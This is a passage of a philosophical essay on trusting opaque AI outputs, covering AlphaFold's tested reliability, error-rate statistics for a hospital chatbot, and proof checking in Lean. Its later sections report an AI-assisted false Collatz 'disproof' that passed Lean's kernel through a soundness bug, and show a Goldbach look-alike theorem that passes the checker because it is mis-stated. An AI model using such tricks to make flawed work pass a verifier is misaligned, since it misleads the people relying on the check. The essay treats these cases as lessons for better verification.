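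Goldman did not require believers to show that the process was reliable. Durán and Formanek do ask this of researchers, who must be able to defend the methods they used to judge a simulation. They list four sources of evidence:

- **Verification and validation.** Verification establishes that the program solves its equations correctly, and validation compares its results with measurements.
- **Robustness analysis.** Researchers see whether differently built models agree, as when one team compared two simulations of an epidemic in Italy, only one of which represented individual people.
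- **A history of successes and failures.**
- **Expert judgement**, which is weak by itself because experts can be idiosyncratic.

*Beyond transparency* (2025) extends the approach to algorithms in general and calls such evidence "reliability indicators". *Epistemology gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions* (2026) proposes another indicator, complementarity, meaning that people and an AI system do better together than either does alone.

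Koskinen grants that this account describes how scientists use opaque tools, but objects that it conflates trust with reliance and leaves out who is responsible. Yet the account does involve responsible people, because somebody has to run the tests and report them honestly. Ortmann (2025) makes this explicit in *Of Opaque Oracles*. Ortmann argues that reliance on an opaque system requires reliability rather than trust, so long as trustworthy researchers have established by experiment that the system is reliable for the purpose at hand.

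Ortmann thus moves trust from the people who understand the machine to the people who tested it. That answers much of Koskinen's challenge, since testers can explain and defend a test without knowing how the machine works. It also fits Hardwig's formula, with the testers as the people who have good reasons. But the testers can answer only for a claim about how often the machine is right, and Koskinen wanted someone to answer for each result.

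### A blind test of protein structures

Ortmann's counterexample to Koskinen is AlphaFold2, a neural network from DeepMind that predicts a protein's three-dimensional shape from its amino acid sequence. Measuring one shape in a laboratory can take months or years, but once someone has measured it, anyone can compare the prediction with the result. This makes proteins unusually well suited to testing predictions.

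The test is a competition called CASP, held every two years. The organisers send entrants the sequences of proteins whose structures laboratories are still measuring, or have just measured but not released, so entrants cannot look up the answers. Entrants have three weeks to return their predictions. According to *Protein structure prediction by AlphaFold2*, the organisers choose proteins that are harder to predict, on average, than a newly measured structure picked at random.

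*Highly accurate protein structure prediction with AlphaFold* (Jumper, Evans and colleagues, 2021) reports the results of the 2020 competition, which drew 146 entries. On 87 protein domains, which are sections of a protein that fold as units, AlphaFold2's median error in the backbone's position was 0.96 ångströms, compared with 2.8 for the next best method. A carbon atom is about 1.4 ångströms wide, so AlphaFold2 typically placed the backbone to within the width of an atom. The researchers then tested it on 3,144 protein chains that laboratories had published after its training data ended, excluding any that closely resembled proteins in that data. The median error on these longer, unselected structures was 1.46 ångströms.

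AlphaFold2 also estimates its own accuracy. During training, part of the network learned to predict, on a scale from 0 to 100, how closely each small region of a structure would match the measured one. Across 10,795 chains, a confidence score of 80 corresponded to a measured accuracy of about 79 on average, although individual chains varied.

An outside team, Terwilliger, Liebschner and colleagues (2023), in *AlphaFold predictions are valuable hypotheses*, compared predictions with structures from X-ray crystallography. They sorted positions along the backbone by confidence score:

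| Confidence score | Median error (ångströms) | Positions wrong by more than 2 ångströms |
|---|---|---|
| Above 90 | 0.6 | 10% |
| 80 to 90 | 1.1 | 22% |
| 70 to 80 | 1.5 | 33% |
| Below 70 | 3.5 | 77% |

For comparison, two crystals of the same protein with different packing typically differed by 0.3 ångströms. Terwilliger and colleagues recommend treating the predictions as "exceptionally useful hypotheses" and confirming important details by experiment. *AlphaFold two years on* describes how the same team took 215 crystal structures for which the usual shortcut, starting from a similar known structure, had probably failed. When the team started from an AlphaFold prediction instead, the shortcut worked for 208 of them.

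These tests support Ortmann. The researchers who ran them can say how wrong AlphaFold2 tends to be, and under what conditions, though they cannot retrace any single prediction. The tests also show how narrow such a record is. AlphaFold2's predictions did not account for ligands, the smaller molecules that bind to a protein, and many drugs are ligands. The competition therefore did not test how well AlphaFold2 predicts the shape a protein takes with a drug attached, which a chemist may want to know.

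### What 300 correct answers prove

The hospital could test its chatbot blind as well. Suppose a pharmacist picks 300 of last month's patient questions at random, works out the answers from references without seeing the chatbot's replies, and finds that every reply was correct. How low must the chatbot's error rate be?

Call the error rate *e*. If errors are independent of each other, the chance of getting through 300 random cases without one is

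*(1 − e)^300*

If *e* were 1 per cent, this would be 0.99^300, or about 0.049, so the chatbot would pass the test slightly less than once in twenty attempts. A worse one would pass less often. Statisticians therefore say, with 95 per cent confidence, that a chatbot that passes has an error rate below about 1 per cent. After *n* cases without an error, the upper limit is roughly 3/*n*.

Even a chatbot that was wrong just under 1 per cent of the time would give nearly 100 wrong answers a month if it answered 10,000 questions. To be 95 per cent confident that the error rate was below one in 10,000, the pharmacist would need to see about 30,000 correct answers in a row. If the chatbot had instead answered 998 of 1,000 questions correctly, its observed error rate would be 0.2 per cent, but the pharmacist could be 95 per cent confident only that the true rate was below about 0.6 per cent.

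The ceiling is also an average over all the questions. Suppose only 15 of the 300 concerned rarely prescribed combinations. Getting all 15 right would put the error rate for those combinations below about 18 per cent, a ceiling too high to reassure a patient taking one. Developers need to test enough rare combinations to support a claim about them.

The calculation gives no ceiling for kinds of cases that the pharmacist didn't sample. Patients at a children's hospital may ask about doses that never came up in the test. People may also try to fool the system, as Brown and colleagues did with their patch. A classifier could pass a test on any number of ordinary photographs and still mistake a seagull beside the patch for a toaster.

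An update raises the same difficulty, because the old model gave the 300 correct answers. The hospital could run the test again, but it would need new questions if the old ones were in the training data or if the developer had used them to choose between versions. If a developer tries 20 versions that are each wrong 1 per cent of the time, each has about a 5 per cent chance of a perfect score. If their errors are unrelated, the chance that at least one gets a perfect score is 63 per cent.

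In *Hallucination, reliability, and the role of generative AI in science*, Rathkopf (2025) agrees with Eamon Duede that relying on past success alone, which Duede calls "brute inductivism", is precarious in new settings. AlphaFold's users have more than past success to rely on. Its developers penalised physically unrealistic structures during training, such as those with atoms too close together, and the evidence for those physical limits comes from outside the training data. Researchers therefore have some reason to expect sensible predictions for proteins unlike any in the tests. Similarly, if a chatbot looked up each pair of drugs in a maintained interaction database, the hospital would have a reason to expect correct answers about pairs the pharmacist never sampled.

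Philosophers who defend trust in unexplainable AI usually attach a condition of this kind. Robertson (2025), in *AI, Trust and Reliability*, for example, supports Baron's view that such trust can be appropriate given a sound inductive basis. A hospital whose patients ask new kinds of question every month can have a long record that is still a poor basis for predicting the AI's next answer.

### Deferring to a better record

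Lange (2025), in *Epistemic Deference to AI*, considers whether users should set their own reasons aside when a system has a sound record that is better than their own. The view that they should, which Lange calls AI preemptionism, adapts Linda Zagzebski's account of human authorities. Its main support is a track-record argument. If the system is right more often than users are, they risk being less accurate when they mix their own judgement with its output than when they adopt the output as it is.

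Suppose each scan either shows a tumour or doesn't, a system reads 98 per cent of scans correctly, a doctor reads 90 per cent correctly, and their errors are unrelated. They will disagree about 11.6 per cent of scans, and the system will be right in 84 per cent of those disagreements. A doctor who always backed her own reading would therefore be wrong in these cases more than five times as often as she was right. But she could do better than the system if she could recognise the other 16 per cent. Preemptionism assumes that she can't, and whether that is true depends on the doctor and the scans.

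Lange rejects it for AI. A system with an impressive record can look infallible, and users may assume that it has already considered whatever they know. It may also leave them with no reasons at all, because it returns a verdict without explaining it. Lange proposes that users give the output great weight but withhold deference in four situations:

1. The question lies outside the area in which the system has proved itself.
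2. There is evidence of bias or recurring errors.
3. A comparably reliable person or system disagrees.
4. The user has reasons that the system plausibly did not consider.

In every other situation the user defers. For someone with no relevant knowledge, this comes close to preemptionism, but even the patient can make some use of the exceptions. She can notice that she never told the chatbot about her kidney disease, though she can't tell whether anyone has tested it on her antibiotic unless the hospital publishes what the test covered. Lange thinks few current systems qualify for this kind of deference, partly because they give users little help noticing when an exception applies. Some narrow medical imaging systems come close to qualifying.

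### Reliable but unsafe

Pritchard (2026), in *Generative AI is untrustworthy*, denies that a high success rate is enough even for the kind of trust people place in objects, which is largely reliance. He accepts that generative AI, the kind behind chatbots, is generally reliable, but argues that it is unsafe in the epistemologists' sense. A true belief is safe if it could not easily have been false.

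Pritchard describes a parachute with a design flaw. It opens on 99 per cent of jumps, but only just each time. He thinks nobody should trust it, because it could so easily fail. He makes the same point about belief with a lottery ticket. Someone who concludes from the long odds that her ticket has lost is almost certain to be right, but she does not know it, because she would have been wrong if a few balls had fallen differently. She could know it by reading the result in a respected newspaper, which takes great care to print the right numbers.

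Pritchard thinks chatbots resemble the parachute. They sometimes fabricate facts and even the sources meant to support them. He attributes this to what Johan Fredrikzon calls "epistemic indifference". A chatbot usually produces truths because it has learned to imitate well-informed people, but it does not aim at truth, so it can easily produce a falsehood. A belief based only on a chatbot's output is therefore not knowledge. A patient who asked the chatbot and then confirmed its reply with a pharmacist could still know that the tablets were safe to take together.

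The parachute example is less persuasive than it looks, because failing on one jump in a hundred is appalling and would alone explain why nobody wants to use the parachute. If a jumper had to choose between a parachute that always opens with difficulty but has failed only once in ten million jumps, and one from a shop where one pack in a hundred is empty but the rest open perfectly, the first would surely be the better choice. Pritchard says that skydivers carry a reserve parachute for safety, not because the main one is unreliable. But if each fails independently once in a hundred jumps, both will fail together only once in ten thousand, so the reserve improves reliability too.

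Near misses still matter because they suggest that failures may occur in conditions the record does not cover. A parachute that barely opens in fine weather may not open in the cold. Likewise, a chatbot that answers one wording of a question correctly and another incorrectly may have scored well only because the testers happened to use the first wording. Testers can investigate safety in this sense by varying the wording or adding irrelevant details and asking again, to see how little it takes to turn a correct answer into a wrong one.

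### How easily is "easily"?

Whether a belief could easily have been false depends on which alternatives count as close. Suppose the chatbot gives the same correct answer about the patient's two drugs when testers ask in a thousand different ways, but invents answers about certain rare drugs. Her belief is safe if the close alternatives are only those in which she asks the same question in other words, but not if they include asking about other drugs.

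Pritchard treats generative AI as a single source, which seems too coarse. A newspaper can print worthless horoscopes and still be an excellent source for lottery results. To show that the patient's belief is unsafe, Pritchard would have to show that fabrication is a real possibility for questions like hers, not just that chatbots sometimes fabricate.

*The epistemic cost of opacity*, by contrast, argues that a doctor can have evidence that an opaque AI system is reliable and still not know that the beliefs he bases on its outputs are true, because from his perspective they could easily be false. By that standard, the patient would not know either, even if the chatbot always got her pair right, since she can't tell whether her pair is one that it makes things up about. But she also can't tell from a pharmacist's manner whether the pharmacist has confused two drugs, so the standard threatens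 to rule out much of what people learn from each other. *The Epistemology of AI-driven Science* (2025) sets a much looser standard. It counts AlphaFold's untested predictions as scientific knowledge and accepts that such knowledge can be opaque. That standard is too loose for the exact position of an atom, since a tenth of even the most confident positions are off by more than 2 ångströms.

Pritchard's case also depends on how the systems work, and some of his evidence is old. He cites a 2019 study to argue that tiny changes to an image can ruin an AI system's description of it. The systems of late 2026 can search references, run programs and revise a draft before they reply. When a system writes a mathematical proof in a formal language, a proof checker can test every step, so readers don't have to rely on the system's claim that the proof is correct.

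Pritchard could treat such checks as independent support, which he allows can lead to knowledge. That is harder to do when the system itself does the checking. A chatbot may look up both drugs in an interaction database before replying to a patient, without her knowing that it did so. She is trusting only the chatbot, yet her belief may be as safe as one she got from a pharmacist who consulted the same database. It would not be perfectly safe, because the system could misread the entry or skip the search. Testers would have to measure how often that happens, since it can't be inferred from the fact that the system is generative.

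### Whether chatbots believe what they say

Pritchard separately proposes that interpersonal trust, the kind that a person can betray, requires at least that informants believe the information they present. Jennifer Lackey's example of a creationist schoolteacher shows why he thinks so. The teacher explains evolution accurately because that is her job, but she privately believes none of it. Her pupils can and should rely on what she tells them, but Pritchard thinks they would feel betrayed if they found out that she didn't believe it.

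Pritchard says a chatbot doesn't meet the condition because it imitates human thought without understanding the language it produces. On this view, a chatbot is no more a candidate for this kind of trust than a thermometer is, so it isn't untrustworthy in the way a liar is. People who feel otherwise have fallen for the "ELIZA effect", named after an early chatbot that seemed to understand its users.

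The teacher example shows convincingly that someone can be reliable without being sincere. Pritchard's claim that AI only imitates has become harder to defend. By late 2026, AI systems had proved theorems that mathematicians had tried and failed to prove for decades, so there was no human proof to copy. We can therefore no longer rule out belief just by calling AI a mimic. But the proofs don't establish that the systems believe their theorems, just as a chess program's original moves don't show that it wants to win.

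Pritchard sees chatbots' readiness to withdraw false claims when users object as another sign of indifference. But an honest informant would also withdraw a false claim. Withdrawing true claims just as readily would be better evidence of indifference, and testers could check for this by objecting to both true and false claims.

Pritchard's conclusion has better support from the testimony gap, the argument that people have nobody to hold to account for an output unless a person vouches for it. A chatbot that believed everything it said could still be unable to answer for it. Pritchard leaves open whether a future kind of AI could deserve interpersonal trust, but he doubts that AI agents will, because developers usually describe them as extensions of generative AI.

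### Errors that people can see coming

Finding out whether anyone can predict which answers will be wrong could settle much of the dispute. Rathkopf argues that the errors that threaten science are those that both change researchers' conclusions and can't be anticipated by any known method. He calls them corrosive hallucinations. An error researchers can anticipate is much less dangerous, because they can check the affected result or leave it out.

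AlphaFold 3, a later version, generates structures by a method that is prone to fabrication. Its developers acknowledged that it may invent plausible structure in parts of a protein that have no fixed shape. Rathkopf points out that it tends to give such parts low confidence scores and draw them as loose, noodle-like strands, so biologists can recognize many of the places where they shouldn't rely on it.

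Such warnings can make a record much more useful. Suppose two chatbots each give 20 wrong answers in a thousand. The first chatbot's errors are scattered at random, while the second marks 50 of its answers as doubtful, and those 50 include 19 of its 20 errors. A patient who gets an unmarked answer from the second chatbot has about a one in a thousand risk of a wrong answer, instead of one in fifty, and a pharmacist can catch nearly all the errors by checking 50 answers instead of a thousand.

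Confidence scores need a tested record of their own, and even AlphaFold's are imperfect. *Fold or flop* notes that these scores reflect only local accuracy, so a prediction can score well throughout and still have its parts wrongly arranged. *AlphaFold2 and CryoEM* describes two proteins from a virus whose predictions scored poorly but fitted the experimental data relatively well. It concludes that researchers must still judge a prediction by its agreement with experiment.

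Testers could run the same kind of study on a chatbot that gives medical advice. Before grading its answers, they would record how confident it was, how much its answers varied with the wording of the question, and whether it had consulted a reference. If Pritchard is right about indifference, many errors should appear among the confident, stable answers, where nothing distinguishes them from correct ones. If nearly all the errors fall among answers the testers had already flagged as doubtful, and this holds for new questions and after updates, it will be hard to argue that the remaining answers could easily have been wrong.

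That result would also partly meet Koskinen's demand for informed responsibility. Hospital staff could decide how much doubt should send a patient to a pharmacist, and defend that decision as a trade-off between missed interactions and needless calls. If they know only that the chatbot is wrong about one pair in 500, all they can tell the patient's brother is that his sister was unlucky, but if they know which pairs it tends to get wrong, he can ask why nobody sent her to the pharmacist.

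## Replacing trust with checks that anyone can run

A patient who accepts a chatbot's reply because the chatbot did well on tests still depends on the people who ran them. Many engineers see this dependence as a flaw that better design should remove. *No One Should Trust AI* (Bryson, 2018) argues for an extreme form of this view, that nobody can trust an AI system and nobody should need to.

The first claim follows from Bryson's definition of trust as a relationship between peers, in which one believes the other's promises without being sure what the other will do. Software is not a person's peer, so a person can't trust it. Someone who prefers Nguyen's account, in which climbers trust their ropes, can reject Bryson's definition and still take the second claim seriously.

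Bryson points out that people have held banks and governments to account for centuries by keeping records of who did what and why, although the brains of those who run them are harder to inspect than any program. She wants developers to do the same by logging who wrote each piece of code, which software and data they used, and how they tested and monitored the system. A company that could not show this diligence would be liable for any damage its system caused. She cites driverless cars as a model and writes that after every fatal crash up to 2018, the world learned within a week what the car had perceived and why it acted as it did.

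Records of this kind keep people answerable and give investigators something to check, but investigators read them only after something has gone wrong. If the chatbot is wrong, good logs may later explain the patient's arrhythmia and protect others, but they can't help her decide tonight whether to take the tablets. To act without trusting the chatbot, she would have to be able to check the reply itself easily, without relying on whoever produced it. Mathematicians have come closest to this, because a computer can check a proof.

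### Trusted parts

Security engineers call a part of a system trusted if its failure can break the security of the whole. Trust in this sense depends on the power to do damage, regardless of anyone's attitude. A bank employee who holds the key to the vault is trusted even if he is a thief, and a patient who takes her tablets on a chatbot's advice trusts it even if she feels uneasy. Engineers therefore try to make the trusted part small enough to examine closely, and to arrange the rest so that its failures do no harm.

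### How a proof checker works

A proof in a mathematics journal skips the steps that experts can fill in for themselves. *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (Hales, 2026) explains that a formal proof includes every step, down to the foundations of mathematics and the basic rules of logic. That is too many steps for people to check by hand, so they use a proof checker. The most popular one among mathematicians is Lean, which Leonardo de Moura introduced in 2013.

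In Lean, a statement describes what would count as a proof of it. For example, a proof of "if A, then B" is a procedure that turns any proof of A into a proof of B. When someone applies this procedure to a proof of A, the checker confirms that the procedure takes proofs of A and that it was given a proof of A, not of some similar statement. All proofs in Lean are built from a small number of operations like this one.

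A small core program called the kernel does this checking. *Type Checking in Lean 4*, a guide to the kernel, explains that the programs people use to find proofs don't need to be trusted, because the kernel checks whatever they produce. The proof can come from a mathematician, a student's guess or ten thousand AI agents. If it contains a mistake, the kernel rejects it.

This is also why a small program can check a very long proof. The core applies the same few rules to the ten-millionth step as to the first, so a longer proof needs more computing time but not a more complicated core. Lean's main library contains nearly 300,000 theorems in 2.5 million lines of code. De Moura (2026) reports in *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* that one new core can check all of it in about 100 seconds.

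A formal proof from an AI system can be checked even if the way the system found it is opaque. In Hardwig's account, a layperson can only have reasons to believe that an expert has reasons for a claim. Someone who downloads a formal proof has the expert's reasons themselves, and a computer can check them even if that person can't follow a line of the proof.

Not everyone can run the check on the largest proofs, still. In September 2026 Anthropic announced a 13-million-line formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, which AI had written in 11 days. A formal proof of the Kepler conjecture, which concerns the densest way to stack spheres, has 500,000 lines and took people about 20 work-years. In Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), the mathematician Kevin Buzzard recalls that Anthropic asked him to look at its proof, but his own computer ran out of memory. He told the company he could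 make no claims about the proof until he had seen it compile. Anthropic then lent him a machine with 96 processor cores and 500 gigabytes of memory, on which he compiled the proof.

### Axioms and the core

A proof checker establishes that a conclusion follows from certain axioms. Lean has three standard axioms and a command that lists every axiom a theorem depends on. Readers need that list because a programmer can add the claim in question as a new axiom, or type "sorry", a placeholder for a missing proof. The Lean community's *Did you prove it?* advises accepting nothing beyond the standard three. Hales cites a 1997 paper that translated ordinary set theory into a logic like Lean's, and translated such a logic back into set theory with some very large infinite sets added. Anyone who accepts the usual foundations of mathematics therefore has little reason to doubt Lean's.

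The core is a bigger worry, because it is a program and programs have bugs. On 25 July 2026 Ramana Kumar published a "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, written with AI assistance. The conjecture says that if you start with any positive whole number and keep halving it when it is even and tripling it and adding one when it is odd, you always reach 1. The disproof passed Lean's core, but it was wrong. de Moura (2026), in *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576*, explains that the core had skipped a check on one kind of definition. It therefore accepted a proof of a contradiction, and anything follows from a contradiction. The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.2* (2026) warned that the bug could get past even the strictest check that Lean's developers recommended. The developers had a fix ready an hour after the report.

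Cautious users also run a second checker that other programmers wrote independently. That didn't help here, because a week-old version of nanoda, the main independent checker, also accepted the disproof. It had an unrelated bug that the newest version no longer had. Paulson (2026), in *Why is it all in the kernel?*, knows of no case in which an independent checker caught an error that a core had let through, and compares the practice to towing a spare car that then breaks down too. De Moura draws the opposite lesson, because the false proof needed two different bugs and an up-to-date nanoda would have rejected it.

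De Moura seems right about this case, but one detail supports Paulson's view. Kumar thinks the timing of the two bugs was a coincidence but can't rule out that the AI model had seen the report of nanoda's bug. Independent checkers give less protection against a system that can read about the faults in each of them. The Lean Language Reference's *Validating a Lean Proof* already classes unreviewed AI-generated proofs as "malicious", its category for code that may exploit bugs or mislead the user.

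### A theorem with the wrong meaning

Most errors need no bug. Boris Alexeev, replying to Rute (2025), in *Standards for Lean proofs of unsolved problems*, called mis-stated theorems the biggest problem when nobody is trying to cheat. Goldbach's conjecture, that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes, makes a good example. The theorem below looks a lot like it:

```
theorem goldbach (n : ℕ) (even : Even n) (big : 6 ≤ n) :
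    ∃ p q : ℕ, p.Prime ∧ q.Prime ∧ (p + q) - n = 0 :=
  ⟨3, 3, Nat.prime_three, Nat.prime_three, by omega⟩
```

The first two lines are the statement, which appears to be that for every even number *n* from 6 upwards, there are primes *p* and *q* such that *p* + *q* − *n* = 0. The last line is the proof, which uses 3 for both primes whatever *n* is. If *n* is 20, Lean evaluates 6 − 20 as 0 rather than −14, because ℕ stands for the whole numbers from zero up, where Lean's convention is that subtracting a larger number from a smaller one gives 0. So the theorem means only that some pair of primes adds up to *n* or less.

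In *The Limits of Machine-Certified Mathematics in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, Karazoupis (2026) used this trick in a theorem that passed six different core checks. Karazoupis also tested the pair 3 and 3 on 999,998 even numbers with ordinary arithmetic, and it gave the right sum for only one.

Some mistakes in a statement come to light because they make it impossible to prove. Buzzard gives a version of Fermat's Last Theorem that doesn't exclude zero. It is false, because 0³ + 0³ = 0³, so the core will never accept a proof of it. The Goldbach look-alike has the opposite fault of being too easy to prove. A finished proof is therefore good evidence that a statement isn't too strong, but it doesn't show that the statement is as strong as intended.

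This affects how far to trust proofs whose statements are very long. The company Axiom has produced a formal proof of the classification of finite simple groups, a list of the basic building blocks of symmetry. Finding out exactly what it proves would mean reading about 5,600 lines of definitions. Buzzard has yet to meet anyone who claims to have checked the definitions of the "sporadic" groups, and he thinks the best evidence that the statement is right is that Axiom's system proved it. That argument would be weak for Goldbach's conjecture, but it is reasonable for a list, because a wrongly defined group would probably leave the real one missing and make the theorem false.

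Readers can also assume too much about what a Lean file covers. OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers in October 2026, and 290 of the theorems in them came with Lean code, according to the Xena post. In about 38 cases, the code does not state the paper's main theorem. One paper claims to prove Lech's conjecture, a problem in algebra from 1960, but its code proves only one of the paper's corollaries. OpenAI never claimed otherwise, but a reader who heard only that the paper came with Lean code could easily think Lean had checked the proof of the conjecture.

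Lean's developers offer a tool called Comparator for part of this problem. A person writes the statement in a separate file, and the tool confirms that the submitted proof proves exactly that statement. The remaining job is much smaller, but it still requires someone who knows both Lean and the subject.

### Three proofs from the autumn of 2026

On 8 September 2026 OpenAI published a proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move. It shows that, under these equations, a smooth outside force can push a fluid from rest to unlimited speeds in a finite time. According to OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026), about 10,000 AI agents found the proof in 88 hours, and GPT-6 Astra took another 17 hours to translate it into Lean and verify it. The Clay Mathematics Institute, which offers $1 million for a solution, had listed four results that would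 each settle the problem, and OpenAI proved the two labelled C and D.

The Next Web's *OpenAI publishes its Navier-Stokes proof* points out that anyone can run the check, so nobody has to take the company's word for the mathematics. That is true of the theorem, once someone has compared the formal statement with the institute's wording. OpenAI's public code repository, *NavierStokesAndEuler*, includes instructions for running Comparator on it.

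Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) found in *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation* that the Lean proof does not correspond to the one in the written paper. An AI translation of a proof usually counts as successful if it passes the checker, so the AI may change the argument along the way. The theorem is still proved, but mathematicians also read proofs to learn methods they can use elsewhere, and the Lean check does not assure them that the argument they are reading works. Bastounis and colleagues also prove that resolving the ambiguities of written mathematics is, in general, harder than any problem a computer can solve. No program can therefore translate faithfully in every case, but a mathematician may still be able to check one translation by carefully comparing it with the paper.

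A proof checker also can't settle who deserves the credit. OpenAI began its effort after hearing a rumour that it later connected with Tristan Buckmaster, a mathematician at New York University, and Levent Alpöge of Anthropic. *Why would you ruin your career?* (Live Science, 2026) reported Buckmaster's view that OpenAI took up the method after hearing of the pair's unpublished work. OpenAI says that its researchers and agents didn't see that work before its release, but that it can't rule out that de-identified data from the pair's use of its products helped improve its models. According to *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (Axios, 2026), the dispute raises the question of whether researchers can safely use AI companies' tools on unpublished discoveries. Answering that question requires records of the kind Bryson wanted, and OpenAI did offer to show the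 two mathematicians its prompts.

In Computational Complexity's *Navier-Stokes and Lean* (2026), Lance Fortnow observes that researchers now use Lean as a time-stamp, to claim a theorem before they have written it up in a way that others can follow.

The second proof relied more visibly on expert judgement. In October OpenAI released a computer-checked proof that pure quantum Yang–Mills theory, which describes the carriers of the strong nuclear force, is mathematically well defined in four dimensions. Proving that such a theory exists requires first defining what would count as one, and a proof checker can't check whether the definition matches what physicists mean. A committee of five outside experts accepted the proof in November. In *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang–Mills Theory* (2026), Douglas, Gross and colleagues said that the earlier human work behind it had not received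 proper credit.

Later that month, as Scott Aaronson reported in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (2026), Anthropic and then OpenAI released proofs of VP ≠ VNP, both with Lean versions. The theorem is about the permanent, a quantity calculated from a square table of numbers. As the table grows, the number of additions and multiplications needed to compute the permanent grows faster than any polynomial. Running Lean can confirm both proofs, but it doesn't show which one better explains why the theorem is true.

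### Thompson's compiler

Checking tools are programs too, and people make them with other programs. *Reflections on Trusting Trust* (Thompson, 1984) shows how far back this dependence goes. A compiler turns the code that programmers write into the code that computers run. Thompson altered one so that whenever it compiled the login program, it added a secret way past the password check. He also made it recognise its own code, so that it added both tricks whenever it compiled a new version of itself. He could then delete the tricks from the written code, because the compiled version would keep adding them to the next one. Anyone who read every line of the login program and the compiler would find nothing wrong. Thompson suggested that it may be more important "to trust the people who wrote the software" than to trust a claim that it contains no hidden tricks.

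Lean's developers face the same difficulty. After the Collatz episode they released a new core, con-leche, with a proof that it never accepts a contradiction, provided that set theory is consistent. Claude wrote the core and the proof under close human supervision. The official core, which had contained the bug, then checked the proof. Con-leche also depends on Lean's compiler, so the developers used AI to translate it into Rust, a programming language with a separate compiler, and proved that the translation follows the same method. A compiler bug would now have to affect both versions in the same way to let a false proof through.

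Similar methods work against Thompson's trick. In 2009 David Wheeler showed that rebuilding the suspect compiler with a second, unrelated one and comparing the results bit by bit can expose the trick. Checking is therefore still worthwhile, because people can avoid relying on any single tool as long as the tools they combine do not share a fault. It is uncertain how well this will hold against AI systems that hunt for bugs. Reviewers of Kumar's disproof, including Claude, could see that it was a cheat, but *can you hear the shape of a lean soundness bug* offers a wager that within a year a false proof will survive scrutiny by both people and AI.

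### Photographs, citations and tablets

Outside mathematics, checks that anyone can run usually establish something narrower than the truth of a claim. For example, some cameras calculate a short fingerprint of each image file and sign it with a secret key. Anyone with the matching public key can confirm that the signature came from the secret key and that the file has not changed since, because altering even one pixel would change the fingerprint. Editors can add a signed entry for each change they make, creating a record of the picture's origin and edits.

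Such a record proves where something came from, not that it is true. If someone uses the camera to photograph a fabricated scene on a screen, the photograph still gets a valid signature. A missing signature proves even less, since most photographs never had one. The hospital could sign its chatbot's replies in the same way. The patient could then prove to her brother that a reply came from the hospital, which would make it harder for the hospital to disown, but the signature would be valid even if the reply was wrong.

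A citation relates more directly to the claim itself, but someone has to open the source to check it. Until then, the patient is trusting the chatbot that the guideline exists, covers her antibiotic and supports the answer. The reader has to do this checking, whereas a proof checker goes through the whole argument automatically.

Most claims about the world have no formal proof. Even OpenAI's theorem is about equations, not water. No real fluid can move infinitely fast, so the equations stop describing a real fluid at the blowup.

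An engineer could state in Lean that the patient's two drugs are safe together, and could get Lean's core to accept a proof by adding the medical facts as axioms. A Lean command would then list every axiom the proof used. Researchers would still have had to establish those facts by giving people both drugs and measuring what happened. The patient would depend on those researchers as much as before, though she would have a list of the claims she was trusting them on.

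## Whether users can keep the duty to check

No proof checker can establish that the patient's two drugs are safe together, so a person has to check, and chatbot companies usually leave this to the user. In its December 2024 terms of use, for example, OpenAI required users to evaluate output for accuracy before using or sharing it, and told them not to rely on it as "a sole source of truth or factual information". The hospital also leaves the checking to patients, though more gently, by advising them at the foot of the page to consult a doctor. Such notices are fair only to people who can check the answer, and protect them only if they actually check it.

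### The case for leaving it to users

In his 1784 essay *What Is Enlightenment?*, Immanuel Kant mocked people who use a book in place of their own understanding and a pastor in place of their own conscience, and who let a doctor choose their diet. He urged readers to have the courage to use their own understanding. A chatbot can now fill all three roles, so his complaint seems even more relevant today.

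Kant wrote that people are to blame for depending on others' guidance when they lack the resolve to think for themselves, not when they lack understanding. His criticism applies to a nurse who could check an AI's answer about two drugs by looking them up but can't be bothered. It applies less to a patient, who mainly lacks the knowledge of pharmacology needed to check.

Another argument for checking is that it helps users understand an answer well enough to apply it to new questions. A user who has learned that an antibiotic slows the breakdown of another drug can work out that a higher dose might matter, or that a related antibiotic might cause the same trouble, while a user who has only read "yes, you can take both" has to ask again each time.

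The best argument for leaving the duty to check with users is that they know what they want the answer for. A tourist and a courier may both ask when the museum shuts, but only the courier loses a day's pay if the answer is wrong. The company that built the chatbot sees the same question from both. Similarly, a patient may know that she has kidney disease and how much another arrhythmia would frighten her, while the people who tested the chatbot had to test it for patients in general. This is a strong reason to let users decide how much certainty they need, but a weaker reason to make them do the checking, because knowing how much an error would hurt doesn't help them find one.

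Hardwig replied to Kant that people who insist on intellectual independence end up with worse beliefs. Matheson (2022), in *Why Think for Yourself?*, quotes Hardwig's advice that where expert opinion is available, one "ought not to make up one's own mind" without first becoming an expert. In Matheson's example, Luna's chemist friend tells her the molecular formula of caffeine. Luna could work it out herself from measurements, but she would be far more likely to make a mistake than to catch one of her friend's.

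Matheson nonetheless thinks that novices can have good reason to think a question through even when they could simply defer. He counts understanding and intellectual virtue among the goods of inquiry, alongside true belief, and argues that thinking for oneself can be worthwhile even if it fails. This is a good reason for Luna to try the calculation when she has time and check her result against her friend's answer. The patient likewise has a reason to read about drug metabolism some day, but that doesn't justify risking her heart tonight by relying on her own conclusions.

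Hardwig and Matheson both discuss people who weigh the evidence themselves, but checking doesn't require that. A patient who rings a pharmacist has checked the chatbot's answer, even though she defers to the pharmacist. Matheson borrows Nathan King's line that autonomy "requires thinking for ourselves, not by ourselves". Hardwig's argument therefore counts against users who prefer their own opinion to an expert's, but not against users who take a chatbot's answer to an expert. Those users still have to decide whom to believe if the chatbot and the expert disagree.

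### Clues for a novice

Alvin Goldman took up that problem in a 2001 paper, *Experts: Which Ones Should You Trust?* He asked how a novice could choose between two experts who disagree, and listed five kinds of clue:

1. the arguments each expert gives, and how well each copes with the other's objections;
2. how many other experts agree with each;
3. what people who assess expertise think of them, as shown by degrees or accreditation, for example;
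4. their interests and biases;
5. their track records.

Goldman had the most hope for track records, because novices can sometimes confirm a result they could never have reached themselves. For example, anyone can check an astronomer's prediction of an eclipse by looking at the sky on the predicted day.

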